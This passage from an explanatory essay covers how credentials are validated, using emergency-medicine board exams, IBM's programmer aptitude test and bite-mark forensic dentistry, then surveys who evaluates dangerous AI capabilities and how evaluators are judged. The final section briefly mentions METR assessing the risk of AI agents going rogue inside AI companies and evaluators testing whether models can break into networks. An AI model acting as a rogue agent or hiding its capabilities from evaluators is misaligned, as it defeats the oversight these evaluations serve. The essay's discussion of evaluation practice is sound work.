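| | Physicians | Residents | Students |
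|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 108.8 | 102.2 | 81.9 |
| Four simulated patients | 69.8 | 66.8 | 41.2 |

The multiple-choice questions separated medical students, residents and physicians. The simulated patients clearly separated the students from the other two groups, but the difference between residents and physicians was small enough to be due to chance. That is a serious limitation because a board rarely has to decide whether to certify a medical student, and its hard decisions are about people who are nearly ready.

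Downing had the same difficulty with the written questions. He used scores on selected questions to predict which group each person belonged to. The predictions were right for all 22 students but misclassified eight of the 22 residency-trained physicians as residents. Even this accuracy is probably overstated, because he derived the prediction rule from the same people.

### When seniority stands in for competence

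Suppose test builders assume that doctors with more training are better, so they keep the questions those doctors answer well and drop the rest. They cannot then cite the doctors' high scores as evidence that the examination measures competence, because the scores would be just as high if it measured familiarity with textbooks.

The field test was slightly less circular than this, because colleagues had nominated the physicians for their skill. But Barker (1987) says in *A Comparison of Basic Science Items and Clinically Relevant Items* that the test's main purpose was to find out which materials separated the groups, so that the team could drop the rest. The team cut the 508 written questions to 363.

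The team also deliberately chose more residency-trained physicians than other physicians because it believed they were "more clearly certifiable". Downing left the other 14 out of his main analysis for a similar reason, although their scores were about the same as the residents'.

These physicians may have learned less from five years in an emergency department than they would have from a residency. Or the examination may have rewarded things that residencies teach, whether or not they help patients. There is some reason to take the second explanation seriously, because colleagues had nominated both groups on the same grounds, but the scores can't settle the matter. It affected many people, since 482 of the 616 candidates who sat the first real examination in February 1980 had qualified through practice.

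Barker used that examination for an experiment with 80 extra questions that did not count towards the result. They covered basic science, such as biochemistry and physiology, came from a collection for second-year medical students, and had no apparent connection with emergency medicine. He compared them with questions that had correlated strongly with performance on the simulated patients in the field test.

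| Average share correct | Residency-trained | Practice route |
|---|---|---|
| Questions linked to the simulations | 74% | 68% |
| Basic-science questions | 53% | 46% |

The basic-science questions did slightly better on a statistical measure of how well they separated the two groups. Hundreds of candidates protested having to answer them.

Barker thinks the explanation is difficulty, because questions that about half the candidates get right spread scores out the most, whatever the subject. The explanation may instead be that the residency-trained doctors had left medical school more recently, since residencies in the field were still new. Either way, a question can separate the expected groups without measuring whether a doctor can treat patients.

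Test builders can avoid the circularity by sorting people according to outcomes. For example, they could give physicians the early records of patients whose diagnoses later became certain, see who diagnoses them correctly, and then check whether those physicians also do better on the examination. Sorting people by years of training is easier, and boards still do it. In *Initial Validity Evidence for the American Board of Emergency Medicine*, Reisdorff, Joldersma and colleagues (2025) support a newer examination, in emergency medical services, with evidence that doctors with fellowship training were more likely to pass. The association was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

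### How much examiners agree beyond chance

ABEM kept simulated patients in its oral examination. *Interexaminer agreement on the American Board of Emergency Medicine oral certification examination* (Bianchi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2003) reports how closely pairs of examiners agreed when they independently scored 186 candidates in October 1999. The pairs agreed on 97% of judgements about critical actions and 95% of judgements about whether performance was acceptable.

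These percentages include some agreement that would have happened by chance. If two examiners pass almost everyone, they will usually agree even if neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when examiners always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two examiners each judge the same 200 candidates:

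| | Second examiner passes | Second examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner passes | 185 | 5 |
| First examiner fails | 5 | 5 |

1. They agree on 190 of the 200 candidates, so observed agreement is 0.95.
2. Each examiner passes 190 candidates, or 95%. By chance, both would pass a candidate 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time, and both would fail one 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905.
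3. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

An agreement rate of 95% sounds excellent, but at least one examiner failed 15 candidates and the two agreed on only five of them. If each examiner had instead passed half the candidates, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. So the 97% that Bianchi and colleagues found is more impressive if candidates often missed critical actions than if they hardly ever did. (Kappa can also look unfairly low when nearly everyone passes, so it is best to publish the whole table.)

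Shorter checklists may make marking more accurate. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (2014) compares long and short checklists in an examination where trained people play the patients and record what the candidate does. They recorded more accurately with short checklists that covered only actions affecting the diagnosis (kappa 0.84) than with long ones (kappa 0.75).

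### Setting the pass mark

According to Downing, most specialty boards in the 1970s set the pass mark so that the lowest-scoring 15 to 20% of candidates failed. This is a poor way to start a profession, because the board would fail some candidates even if nearly all of them were competent, and would certify many incompetent candidates if most of the group were incompetent.

The alternative is to decide how much a competent person should be able to do. Meskauskas and Norcini (1981) accept that this takes judgement, and recommend stripping out irrelevant factors so that other people could reproduce the judgement. A common way to do this is the Angoff method, which bears the name of the American testing specialist William Angoff:

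1. A panel of judges agrees on a description of a candidate who is only just competent enough to pass.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly.
3. Each judge's estimates add up to the score that the judge expects from this candidate.
4. The average of those totals is the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions.

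| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The pass mark is 3.2 out of 5, so a candidate needs four correct answers. Judge C alone would have passed candidates with three. The panel should find out why before it averages Judge C's mark with the others. Judge C might have a lower standard, or might have noticed that the questions are harder than they look.

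The first step, picturing a borderline candidate, is especially hard in a new profession because the judges have never seen anyone barely pass. They may instead picture their weakest colleague, or themselves ten years ago. Experts also forget how difficult things once were for them. Judges can check their estimates against results from a field trial. If they expect 80% of borderline candidates to correctly answer a question that only half of the best practitioners got right in the trial, the estimate or the question is probably wrong.

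### What a pass means when few applicants are competent

Even a fairly accurate examination can certify many incompetent people if most applicants are incompetent. Suppose that 40 of 200 applicants are competent, and that the examination gives the right result 80% of the time for both groups. Then 32 competent and 32 incompetent applicants would pass, so half of the people certified would be incompetent.

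| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Not competent | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

Only half of the 64 people who pass are competent. The board could truthfully advertise its examination as 80% accurate, but an employer who hired a certificate holder would have only a 50% chance of getting a competent evaluator.

If 160 of the 200 applicants were competent, the same examination would pass 128 competent people and eight incompetent ones, so 94% of the certificate holders would be competent. The share of applicants who are competent is called the base rate. In general, if *b* is the base rate and *q* is the examination's accuracy for both groups:

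share of passes who are competent = bq ÷ [bq + (1 − b)(1 − q)]

The base rate of competence among applicants for a new credential may well be low, because the work is fashionable, few people have done it, and many applicants come from fields that overlap with it only partly. Entry requirements related to competence can raise the base rate before the examination starts. ABEM's requirement of a residency or years of practice may have improved its results in this way.

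A second examination also helps. In the example, another test with the same accuracy would leave about 26 competent people and six incompetent ones, so 80% of those who passed both would be competent. However, about 14 of the 40 competent applicants would fail one test or the other. These figures also depend on the two tests' errors being unrelated, and someone who is merely good at examinations might pass both. ABEM's 1980 examination used two different kinds of test. Candidates took the written part in February, and those who passed it were tested with simulated patients in May.

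### Checking scores against performance at work

When Maatsch's team began, there was little evidence that any specialty's certificate was a sign of better care. Downing reviews an early study in which specialists examined the records of 406 hospital admissions. The quality of care had little to do with whether the doctor was certified, and more to do with whether the patient was in a teaching hospital.

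The team later compared examination scores with "chart-stimulated recall", in which an interviewer goes through doctors' own patient records with them and asks them to explain their decisions (Maatsch, Huang et al., 1983, *Predictive Validity of Medical Specialty Examinations*). The team concluded that scores on the second part of the examination, the simulated patients, were valid predictors of the quality of care.

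This is better evidence than a comparison of seniority, because it concerns real patients and decisions that doctors made at work. But chart-stimulated recall is also a kind of oral examination, so a doctor's results on both could reflect how well they explain decisions or speak the language rather than how well they treat patients.

Schwartz and Babineau (2021), in *Quarantine the Oral Boards*, argue that the oral examination is expensive and that nobody has shown that it predicts clinical competence. The second claim is quite reasonable if competence must be measured by patient outcomes, but too strong if chart-stimulated recall also counts as a measure.

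Some later studies addressed the easier question of whether people found the examination realistic. *Initial Validity Analysis of the American Board of Emergency Medicine* (2017) describes a survey of candidates on whether the cases in a new computer-supported format resembled their practice. *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination* (Gottlieb, Holzman and colleagues, 2026) also draws on volunteers' opinions of how realistic and clear the board's latest examination is. Realism is useful, but candidates can find a case realistic even if the marks are wrong.

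### Knowledge tests, practical examinations and blind proficiency tests

Barker concluded from the emergency medicine research that simple multiple-choice exams could replace expensive formats when the aim is to measure thinking skills. The evidence looks strong at first, since scores on the written questions correlated at 0.83 with ratings on the simulated patients across everyone in the field test.

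However, much of that correlation probably comes from mixing students with physicians, since the students did badly on everything. In Lindenfeld's smaller set of questions and cases, the correlation was 0.67 for everyone together but only 0.25 among the physicians and 0.30 among the residents. Correlations tend to shrink when people are similar, and four cases measure anyone's skill only roughly. But a board has to choose among people at about the same level, and within such groups the knowledge test only weakly predicted how well people managed a simulated patient.

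A practical examination has its own blind spot, because candidates know that someone is watching. A blind proficiency test avoids this, because the case with a known answer arrives with the ordinary work and the practitioner doesn't know that it is a test. To run one, a tester needs to:

1. Find or make cases whose answers are certain, such as an X-ray of a possible fracture that surgery later confirmed or ruled out.
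2. Include cases where nothing is wrong, or a practitioner could score perfectly by always raising the alarm.
3. Slip the cases into normal work without any telltale differences.
4. Count missed problems and false alarms separately.

| Kind of test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether someone knows the facts and can choose the best of several answers | Whether they would notice the problem without a list of options |
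| Practical examination | Whether they can do the task when they are trying their best | Shortcuts and carelessness on an ordinary day |
| Blind proficiency test | How often they get the right answer in normal work | Why they got it wrong, and how they would handle emergencies too rare or dangerous to stage |

Blind tests need many cases. A practitioner who gets one case in ten wrong has a 35% chance of handling ten test cases without a mistake (0.9^10). A test needs 29 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of that practitioner's errors. A new profession with few practitioners and few settled answers may take years to collect that many, although a tester who can plant a known ability in an AI model could create some of them.

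A board can also check its examiners with candidates whose level of performance is known in advance. *Performance of Standardized Examinees* describes how medical residents were trained to pose as students in a practical examination in 1994–95 and to perform at set levels. They did this consistently enough that the paper recommended them as a possible check on scoring. If an examiner gives a high mark to someone who has deliberately left out half the essential steps, the board can tell that the examiner made a mistake, even if it has no certified examiners.

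## When a credential certifies the wrong skill

An exam with well-trained examiners and a carefully chosen pass mark can still select the wrong people if it measures a real ability other than the one the job depends on. Such an exam lacks construct validity. Suppose a restaurant hired cooks by how fast they could chop onions. The scores would hardly change from day to day, and the fastest candidates would have a real skill, but the restaurant would learn very little about whether they could cook.

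A test that measures the wrong skill is harder to notice than one that measures nothing. If results were random, the same person might pass in March and fail in April, and people would complain. With the wrong skill, candidates can still get stable scores, and everyone who passes visibly knows something. Examiners can also still agree with each other, so the agreement statistics that ABEM published would not reveal the problem.

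A credential can end up certifying the wrong skill in at least three ways. Test builders may choose what is easy to test, a profession may certify people in a method before anyone has shown that it works, or the job may change after people have qualified for it.

### Testing what is easy to test

In the 1950s, companies that bought computers needed programmers, but hardly anyone had programmed before. Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing, says in *Communications of the ACM* (2011) that employers "didn't quite know what they were looking for" beyond signs of enthusiasm, such as a twinkle in the eye. Many turned to aptitude tests full of logical and mathematical puzzles. The most popular, according to Ensmenger's *Programmer aptitude?*, was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test (PAT), which had three parts made up of number sequences, diagrams and word problems. Employers used PAT scores much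 as they would have used a certificate.

The test was attractive in a new occupation because a clerk with an answer key could mark it. An employer with no programmers could therefore examine applicants, but only on what could be marked without a qualified examiner.

Nobody seems to have worked out which parts of programming were hard before choosing tests for it. *Cognitive Predictors of Success in Computer Programmer Training* criticises earlier research on selection for trying out interest scales and aptitude tests as overall predictors of success without studying the thinking that particular programming tasks require. A programmer's work also includes finding out what the people who want the program need and tracking down mistakes in other people's code. Some advocates of testing steered employers away from selecting for the ability to find out what people need. One, quoted by Ensmenger,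 advised looking for chess players and people who preferred intellectual challenge to "interpersonal relations".

Time limits were another problem. Jack Wolfe, who designed a five-hour alternative described in *The Walden Programmer Analyst Aptitude Test*, complained that timed tests favour fast workers over slower ones who are often more accurate. Wolfe had a rival product to promote, but his complaint is reasonable because a fast programmer's mistakes can easily waste more time than their speed saves.

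The PAT did predict how well people performed in one employer's programming course. ERE, a recruitment site, describes how the employer compared PAT scores with course results, starting with a group of 107 people. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.46, and the employer found the test a significantly better predictor than interviews. At a correlation of 0.46, PAT scores account for about 21% of the variation in course results (0.46²).

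But doing well in a course is different from doing well at a job. Suppose that course results correlate at 0.4 with later performance at work, and that the PAT predicts performance at work only by predicting course results. Multiplying the PAT's 0.46 correlation with course results by 0.4 gives a correlation with job performance of about 0.18. An applicant who scored two standard deviations above average on the PAT, roughly the top 2%, would on average be 0.37 standard deviations above average at the job. That is better than about 64% of applicants, which is useful to know but far from the top 2%.

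In their *Computer Personnel Research Group Programmer Performance Prediction Study* (1964), Reinstedt, Hammidi and colleagues tried to measure the link with work directly. They gave the PAT and several other tests to 534 working programmers at 24 companies and compared the results with ratings of their job performance. This is the right comparison, but it has two weaknesses. Ratings may partly reward people for being quick or likeable, so a test can predict good ratings without predicting good programs. Companies had also presumably turned away many low scorers already, and a correlation within such a similar group understates how useful a test is.

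*A Review of Research on the Selection of Computer Programmers* (1961) covers studies of both training and job performance and describes their findings as consistent. McNamara and Hughes wrote both the review and the PAT. They may well have been right, but employers would have had more reason to trust a review by somebody else.

The PAT was probably better than no test, or than looking for a twinkle in the eye. A high score was mostly evidence that someone could solve short puzzles quickly and had a somewhat better chance of passing a course. It was a mistake to treat it as evidence that they could program.

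### Certifying people before validating the method

Forensic dentists routinely identify human remains by comparing the teeth with dental records. Some also compare marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth, which is much harder because a bite usually involves only the front teeth, and skin stretches, swells and heals.

Early evidence suggested that identifying people from bite marks might not work. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US standards agency NIST, describes a 1960 experiment by the British anatomist Ron Fearnhead. He correctly matched models of people's teeth to their bites in cheese, apples and chocolate. He then found that a model from someone who had bitten none of the food fitted the marks just as well. He concluded that courts should never identify a person from tooth marks in flesh.

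In 1975 a California court accepted bite-mark evidence in a case with an unusually clear mark, and other courts followed without asking for proof that the method worked in general, as Zalman and Windell recount in *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*. The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) was founded in 1976 and began certifying dentists as "diplomates". It published its first guidelines on bite marks in 1986.

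The best-known attempt to supply a scientific basis for bite-mark comparison came in 1984, after courts had begun admitting the evidence and the board had begun certifying examiners. Researchers took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax and estimated that the chance of two people's bites matching was less than one in six trillion. This figure assumed that the measurements were independent of each other. If five features each occur in one person in ten, for example, only one person in 100,000 has all five when the features are independent (0.1^5), but one in ten does when they always occur together.

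PCAST, the council of scientists that advised the US president, reports that other researchers compared 344 dental casts and found 32 five-tooth matches. Under the 1984 model, the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

Nobody had tested whether certified examiners agreed on the basics, either, until the forensic dentists Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty did. Freeman was a former president of the board, and Innocence Project's *Why Bite Mark Evidence Should Never Be Used in Criminal Trials* says that the number of wrongful convictions alarmed them both. Their 2015 study, *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, tested the first stages of a procedure that the board had developed for its members. They put photographs of 100 injuries online, some suspected bites and some not, with no information about the cases. They contacted 103 diplomates,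 and 39 completed all 100 cases (PCAST counts 38).

The examiners had to answer three questions:

1. Is there enough evidence to give an opinion on whether this is a human bite mark?
2. Is it a human bite mark, suggestive of one, or not one?
3. Can you make out distinct arches and the marks of individual teeth?

They agreed unanimously on the first question in only four of the 100 cases, and at least 90% of them agreed on it in 20. Across all three questions, agreement reached 90% in only eight cases.

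Sauerwein and colleagues point out that this measured agreement, not accuracy, since nobody knew the right answers. But disagreement limits how accurate the examiners can be. If 60% of them choose the most popular answer, at most 60% can be right. So in the other 92 cases, more than a tenth of the examiners must have got at least one question wrong, assuming each question had a right answer. These questions come before the step that matters most in court, deciding whose teeth made the mark.

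A few experiments have tested that step, and PCAST reviewed them.

| Year | Examiners | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Two | Match bites in pig skin to the teeth of 24 volunteers | 28% wrong for fresh bites, 84% after a day |
| 2001 | 32 diplomates | Compare four bite marks with seven sets of teeth | Called 11% of the comparisons with the wrong teeth at least a possible match |
| 2001 | Ten diplomates | Choose between two possible sources for bites in pig skin | 15.9% false positives |
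| 2010 | Nine diplomates, among 29 examiners | Judge bites by someone whose teeth they had not seen | Blamed somebody else 17% of the time |

The two experiments from 2001 were probably too easy. The right set of teeth was nearly always among the choices, so an examiner could do well by picking the closest fit. In a real case, the police may have the wrong suspect. In the first experiment, three of the four "correct" answers were simply the people a court had convicted.

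Experience didn't seem to help much. In an Australian study that PCAST describes, 15 forensic dentists looked at six marks, and those with more than 20 years' experience tended to differ most over whether the marks came from human teeth. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of the conditions for real skill, since examiners rarely learn for certain who made a bite mark.

PCAST concluded in 2016 that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards of validity. It advised against spending much money on trying to make the method valid because it thought the chances of success were low.

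The board's certificate requires an examination and more than two years' experience, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, and one study found that practitioners generally followed the board's procedures for collecting evidence. But collecting evidence properly helps only if somebody can interpret it. Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023) gives an example from Wisconsin, where one dentist, Rawson, reviewed another's work in the case against a man named Stinson and testified that it complied with the board's standards. It may have complied, but DNA testing later excluded Stinson as the source of saliva on the victim's sweater, and Stinson left prison in 2009.

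### The board's reply

The board and two other organisations of forensic dentists answered the NIST review in 2023. Their reply, Ainsworth's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, accepts that DNA has shown some past opinions to be wrong. But it says the misidentifications date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that critics still judge today's dentists by standards the profession has abandoned.

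According to Forensic Resources, the board has not allowed its members to declare an exact match since 2016, and the strongest conclusion they can give is that a person is "not excluded as having made the bitemark". This is an improvement because jurors are less likely to convict someone on that phrase alone. But an examiner still needs the same skill to use it properly, since "not excluded" is informative only if the examiner would have excluded most other people. Sauerwein and colleagues cite an experiment with bites on cadavers in which up to about 16% of unrelated sets of teeth could not be ruled out. At that rate, 16,000 people in a city of 100,000 adults would be "not excluded". An examiner who wrongly excludes the real biter can mislead the police just as badly.

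Ainsworth also objects that Freeman and Pretty's study was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. PCAST partly answers this, because it had a statistician, Karen Kafadar, review the raw data. Ainsworth adds that nobody had documented whether the examiners had clear criteria or had practised applying them consistently, and suggests that studies like this one may have exposed inadequate training rather than a flaw in the interpretation of bite marks. That would not defend the certificate, because it would mean the board had certified dozens of people without noticing that their training was inadequate.

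The reply also says that an outside body accredits the board and had just renewed its accreditation until 2028. The accreditor evaluates the board's guidelines and follows an international standard for organisations that certify people. This is some evidence that the board runs its certification in an orderly way, but it can't show that examiners can tell who bit someone. Only testing them on bites whose source is known can show that. Ainsworth says that ethics committees are reluctant to approve such experiments, which is a good reason for the lack of evidence but doesn't justify certifying people without it.

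### A job that changes after people have qualified

A credential that was accurate when someone earned it can become misleading if the work changes. When hospitals adopted keyhole surgery, for example, surgeons' existing qualifications were still good evidence that they could do open operations, but not that they could do keyhole ones.

Bite-mark examiners are a less obvious case. If Ainsworth is right that the profession has abandoned its old standards, the job has changed since many diplomates qualified. Yet they renew the certificate every five years through continuing education, without another examination, according to O*NET OnLine. Someone who passed when the board still allowed examiners to declare a match could therefore hold the same certificate as someone who passed under the new rules. Continuing education may have covered the changes, but it gives the board little evidence that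 older members learned them. Sauerwein and colleagues found no recent information on how closely practitioners follow the 2018 guidelines.

Employers can also keep using a test long after it has gone out of date. In *Programmer aptitude?*, one reader of Ensmenger's history recalls that a textile company was still using the IBM test to choose trainee programmers in 1978. Six project managers interviewed the ten highest scorers and picked five. The interviews gave managers of working programmers a say, but only over candidates who had done well on the test's puzzles.

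A board can deal with this in two ways. It can name the exact task on the certificate, so that people don't assume a certificate in open gallbladder surgery covers all gallbladder surgery. Or it can make the certificate expire and re-examine people when the task has changed. The second is more expensive and only works if the board notices the change. That was easy when the ABFO rewrote its own rules, but it is harder when even practitioners don't notice what has changed, as happened with keyhole surgery. An AI evaluator's certificate would probably need both.

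### Why these credentials persist

One reason is that the people who hold a credential usually control it. The ABFO both writes the guidelines for bite-mark evidence and certifies the people who use them. Sauerwein and colleagues could not find out how it had developed the latest version. Outsiders who question the method are easy to dismiss as unqualified. Ainsworth calls it a "significant shortcoming" that the NIST authors were not forensic dentists. This objection has some merit, because specialists know details that outsiders miss. But if only certified examiners may judge the method, the career of everyone who judges it will depend on the result.

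Zalman and Windell, discussing an editorial in which 11 forensic dentists defended bite-mark evidence, attribute the resistance partly to groupthink and cognitive dissonance. These explanations are hard to test and could be applied to almost anyone who refuses to change their mind. Insiders also sometimes look for problems themselves. Freeman, for example, had led the board. When Mary and Peter Bush began the research that found those matching teeth, they had preliminary support from some bite-mark analysts, according to Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past*.

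Other institutions also rely on the credential. Courts tend to follow earlier courts, so the 1975 decision carried more weight each time another judge cited it. When PCAST published its findings, the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories' *The 2016 PCAST Report* (2016) appealed to the respect that forensic disciplines had earned in court over the past century. That argument is circular if judges respected the evidence mainly because certified experts presented it. The National District Attorneys Association instead attacked PCAST's independence because PCAST's co-chair, Eric Lander, was on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. His board membership was fair to disclose, but it doesn't change the error rates, which came from other people's experiments.

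Texas's forensic science commission recommended in 2016 that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons, and Texas courts have followed that recommendation. As of 2024, no other US jurisdiction barred the evidence, according to the American Bar Association.

The third reason is that people rarely trace a failure back to the credential. A wrongful conviction usually has several causes, so everyone involved can blame somebody else. Often nobody discovers the mistake. Iowa State University (2019) quotes the statistician Alicia Carriquiry, who says that without objective and reliable methods "we have no idea how many times we're making the wrong decision". Similarly, employers who used the PAT could see when someone with a high score turned out to be a bad programmer, but they didn't find out about the good programmers they had rejected, who went to work somewhere else.

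Even an examiner who suspects a mistake may blame the wrong thing. Zalman and Windell describe a Michigan case in which the forensic dentist Pamela Hammel had trouble in 1991 lining up two suspects' teeth with the bite marks. She later testified that a colleague, Allan Warnick, had assured her that a renowned expert had seen the material. Hammel decided that "the problem was with me" and testified that both men's teeth fitted. Years later she learned that the expert had never received the material, and she testified for the defence, without pay, at retrials in 2003 and 2004, where juries acquitted both men. The prosecutor's office in a neighbouring county responded to doubts about Warnick by refusing to approve warrants that rested mainly on his opinion that a suspect had made a bite, but this did not address the method itself.

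Counting known failures can also make a bad credential look better than it is. Ainsworth notes that the Innocence Project's website listed only eight flawed bite-mark cases among 204 exonerations, against 58 involving serology (tests on blood and other body fluids). But these numbers depend on how often courts use each technique. Suppose courts relied on bite marks in 100 trials and got eight wrong, and on serology in 10,000 trials and got 58 wrong. Bite marks would account for far fewer wrongful convictions, even though their error rate was 8% and serology's was about 0.6%. PCAST says that bite marks play a key role in only a small proportion of cases, so a small number of exonerations doesn't show that the examiners are usually right.

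NIST published its final report in March 2023 with the same conclusions as the draft. Soon afterwards, the federally supported standards committee for forensic dentists lost its authority to write standards for recognising or comparing bite marks, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023). The American Board of Forensic Odontology still announced two new diplomates for 2025 and planned a workshop on bite-mark evidence for February 2026.

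## Who evaluates dangerous capabilities now and how they were trained

Unlike forensic dentists, evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities have no certificate of their own to defend. The first evaluators are already at work, and companies and governments have had to choose them in other ways.

The AI companies' own teams do the main assessments. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from the companies' industry body, describes an internal team that first tests what a model can do and then tests the company's safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the results, try other methods or supply expertise that the company lacks, but the report recommends this only "where appropriate". Company employees therefore probably have much of the field's practical experience.

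The best-known evaluators outside those teams are a mixture of public bodies, nonprofits and businesses.

| Organisation | What it is | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government body | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government body, formerly the US AI Safety Institute | Reports with AISI in late 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
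| METR | Nonprofit | Risk assessments at several AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Private organisation | Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit specialising in biological risks | Evaluations for Anthropic |
| Faculty | AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture | Leading Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluation teams can be very small. In October 2026, METR placed six people in Anthropic's offices, and three METR staff published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. These are project teams, not METR's whole staff.

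The supply of evaluators looks much bigger if it includes everyone who checks AI systems for a living, but some of this work has little to do with dangerous capabilities. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports that in the UK alone, more than 500 companies offer some kind of "AI assurance" and about 80 specialise in it. Assurance includes work such as auditing recruitment software for bias, which a New York City law requires. Someone who does this well has useful statistical skills but may never have tried to get a model to break into a network.

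### What the work requires and where people learn it

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that the field needs technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They agreed much less about what this means in practice. They listed a wide range of methods and did not share a definition of "evaluation".

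Most thought one person was unlikely to be expert in all three areas, and preferred a team of specialists who can explain their work to each other. Some favoured recruiting people who had done similar checks in finance or cybersecurity. One auditor had worked with data scientists from finance, where testing models is an established job, and found that their methods carried over to other uses of AI. Such adjacent-field substitution seems to suit grading and statistics. It is less suited to elicitation, because a bank's risk model, unlike a language model, doesn't perform better when someone rewords the question.

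Several interviewees said that evaluating the most capable models requires different practices, along with experts on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. One estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is even roughly right, an evaluator who spent 2023 and 2024 testing chatbots would have had to relearn much of the job, and a grandfathering clause that counted those years would credit partly obsolete experience.

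Research fellowships are one way into the field. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) supported *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one of the few studies of how people judge evaluators. MATS paid the two lead authors stipends and supplied a research manager. *Audit Cards* draws on a review of 25 earlier papers, scores for 20 evaluation reports and 21 governance frameworks, and interviews with ten experts.

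A project like this is good practice in reading an evaluation critically and noticing what its report leaves out, but it doesn't involve designing a dangerous task, eliciting a model's ability to do it or keeping the test contained. Another fellow might spend the same months building and running tests. What fellows learn about evaluation depends heavily on their project, so an employer would learn more from a fellow's work than from the programme's name. By the growth formula for apprenticeships, a fellowship adds to the supply of evaluators only if its graduates stay in evaluation.

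Some training aims more directly at checking AI systems. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals has a course in AI governance. These subjects are much broader than dangerous capabilities. People still seem to learn elicitation mainly on the job, as Apollo Research's staff do when they develop their "feeling for the model".

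### How people judge evaluators today

Staufer and Yang interviewed ten people from companies, nonprofits and government bodies. They report that people assess evaluators mostly informally, from impressions of their work and their reputation. They attribute this to three interviewees, one who designs and writes up evaluations and two who research policy. That is thin evidence, but the finding is easy to believe because there is so little else to judge evaluators by. Groves and colleagues likewise say that companies have limited evidence about the quality of the assurance providers they might hire.

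Reputation worked well enough for the first French pilots because officials had watched them fly. AI evaluators do most of their work in private, so their reputations depend on what they publish, and they publish little about themselves. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed various details.

| What the report disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
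| Resources, such as model access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Evaluators' background, such as their track record | 3 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |

Even the three reports in the last row gave these details mostly for people hired to provide a human comparison, not for the evaluators.

The specialist evaluators did no better than the companies at describing who did the work. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or AISI. None of the seven got full marks on this measure, and three got zero. The three reports with full marks came from the AI developers Cohere, Google and Meta. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report with a zero may describe excellent work.

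One interviewee said the omissions happen because evaluators are short of time and because some believe the technical details show well enough how good an evaluation is. That belief is partly right, since an expert reader can spot a badly designed task or too small a token budget. But even an expert can't easily tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator tested it poorly. It would help a lot to know how often the same team had missed an ability that others later found.

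*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI companies' safety claims are accurate. Evaluators are supposed to help, but the public can't check them very well either.

Reputation also makes it hard for newcomers to get started. Companies decide whether to give outsiders access to unreleased models, and a company worried about leaks will prefer people with a track record, so a new team can't get the access it needs to build one. This is a practical version of the regress, but a new team can get around it by testing models that are already public, publishing its methods and letting established evaluators try to reproduce the results. If it draws more capability out of a model than they did, it has shown skill at elicitation without needing anyone's permission.

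### The overlap between evaluators and companies

Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and the evaluators companies hire. They cite *Going pro?* for this, but its 15 interviews can't measure the size of a workforce, so the claim is better treated as an informed impression.

Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and company employees. The two groups know the same people and often belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". (Bogen also co-wrote *Going pro?*, so the two works are not entirely independent evidence.)

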